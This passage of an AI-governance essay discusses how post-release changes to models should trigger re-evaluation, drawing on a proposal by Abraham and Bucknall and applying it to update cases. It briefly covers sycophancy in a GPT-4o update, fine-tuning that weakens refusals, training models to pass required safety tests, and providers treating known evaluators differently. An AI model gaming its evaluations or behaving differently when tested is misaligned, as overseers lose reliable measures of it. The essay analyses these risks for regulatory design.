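The gradual view could also give developers an excuse to postpone their promises, because if no date is the real release, a company can keep calling a widely available model a preview. DeepSeek labeled V4-Flash a "preview" for fourteen weeks while API customers were using it. Rules should therefore depend on who can use a model and for what, as SB 53's definition of deployment does, rather than on the developer's label.

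Publishing a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and DeepSeek with V3.2, comes closest to a single moment of release because it can't be undone. A developer should complete its most demanding tests before this step. The publication date is easy to establish, but Sol doesn't have one because OpenAI has kept the model's weights private.

Other dates matter too, even though publication is irreversible. A close substitute for the largest version of GPT-2 was public eleven weeks before OpenAI released it. After a model is published, other companies can host it with different filters or train it further.

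The EU's one-third threshold would miss most of that further training. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so if the number of parameters stays the same, reaching a third of the original compute takes a third as many tokens. For a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses one million tokens, one five-millionth of that amount, and can be enough to weaken its refusals. The developer cannot undo publication, but the model people use can keep changing afterwards.

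### Three triggers instead of one date

Abraham and Bucknall propose duties that depend on what changed after launch. They describe three triggers and give numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

A capability trigger requires the provider to repeat its full evaluation. It applies when scores on a set of benchmarks move beyond a limit, when refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or when the model gains a dangerous capability. A drift trigger requires the provider only to update its documentation. It applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts move too far from their earlier pattern, for instance because the model follows a required format less often.

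Under a component trigger, the provider must log changes around the model's weights within a fixed period, whether or not anyone has measured an effect. These include changes to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval (how the system looks up information), routing, tools, reasoning budgets and tokenizers (which split text into tokens).

The table shows how the triggers would probably have worked in five cases, assuming moderate thresholds.

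| Change | Capability | Drift | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Probably not | Probably | Not from new weights alone |
| Bug in Claude's sampling code, August 2025 | No | Only if a test caught it | Sampling code is not on the list |
| Length limits in Claude Code's prompt, April 2026 | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Probably not | Probably | Yes, for the new effort slider |
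| GPT-6 Luna, 29 October 2026 | Depends on the threshold | Probably | Not from new weights alone |

The proposal works best for changes like the one to Claude Code's prompt. A log entry on 16 April would have given users a likely cause when the tool seemed worse, and writing it would have taken Anthropic a few minutes.

The triggers would have had less effect on the GPT-4o update. The drift trigger would probably have applied, but it would only have required OpenAI to describe the change more fully, which would not have stopped the update. A capability trigger could have stopped it only if the required tests had already covered sycophancy.

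A threshold also needs a fixed baseline, which the proposal does not specify. If the scores are taken at face value, the model served to free ChatGPT users dropped 2.9 points on HealthBench on 7 October 2026 and another 2.2 on 29 October. Under a three-point limit, neither update would have triggered a new evaluation if each version were compared only with the previous one. A comparison with August would have shown a drop of 5.1 points. Providers should therefore compare each version with the last one that went through the full tests.

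### Over-reporting and tuning to the test

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to compliance costs and added exposure to audits. They do not discuss what happens if the triggers produce too many reports. If a provider checked 20 models for drift every day, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 365 reports a year on unchanged models, and a 0.1% rate would produce about seven.

A stricter significance level only solves part of the problem, because a test with a very large set of prompts can still reliably detect a real change that is too small to matter. The drift trigger should therefore depend on the size of the change as well as its statistical significance.

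False alarms from the capability trigger would be far more burdensome. For GPT-5.6, attacks on the safeguards by outside testers alone took over a month. The August version of Sol launched only 28 days after the July version, so OpenAI could not have repeated all that testing between the two launches. A provider that had to repeat it for every borderline result might postpone useful safety fixes or avoid running tests that could trigger a report.

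One solution would be to let providers declare routine changes in advance. The EU's AI Act already allows something similar for high-risk systems, where changes the provider planned for in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. OpenAI could declare, for example, that it will adjust ChatGPT's tone several times a year, and list the tests for flattery and medical accuracy that each adjustment must pass. An update within those limits would need only a dated log entry with the results, while one that failed a test would need a fuller review before launch.

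Another weakness of a fixed set of tests, which Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge, is that providers may train their models to do well on the required prompts while behaviour elsewhere gets worse. This can happen without any intention to cheat, as it did when Meta's developers trained V12 too closely to an automated score. A public safety test with a legal penalty would create a much stronger temptation to train for the test.

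Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret prompts, though they don't expect either to remove the problem. Changing the tests makes it harder to compare results from one year to the next, so a regulator would need to keep some of the old prompts. Secret prompts are useful only while the provider cannot recognise them.

Outside testers also need permission. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause against competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among the reasons. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for benchmarking done in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. The notice should come after the tests, because a provider warned in advance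 could look for the testers' accounts and treat them differently.
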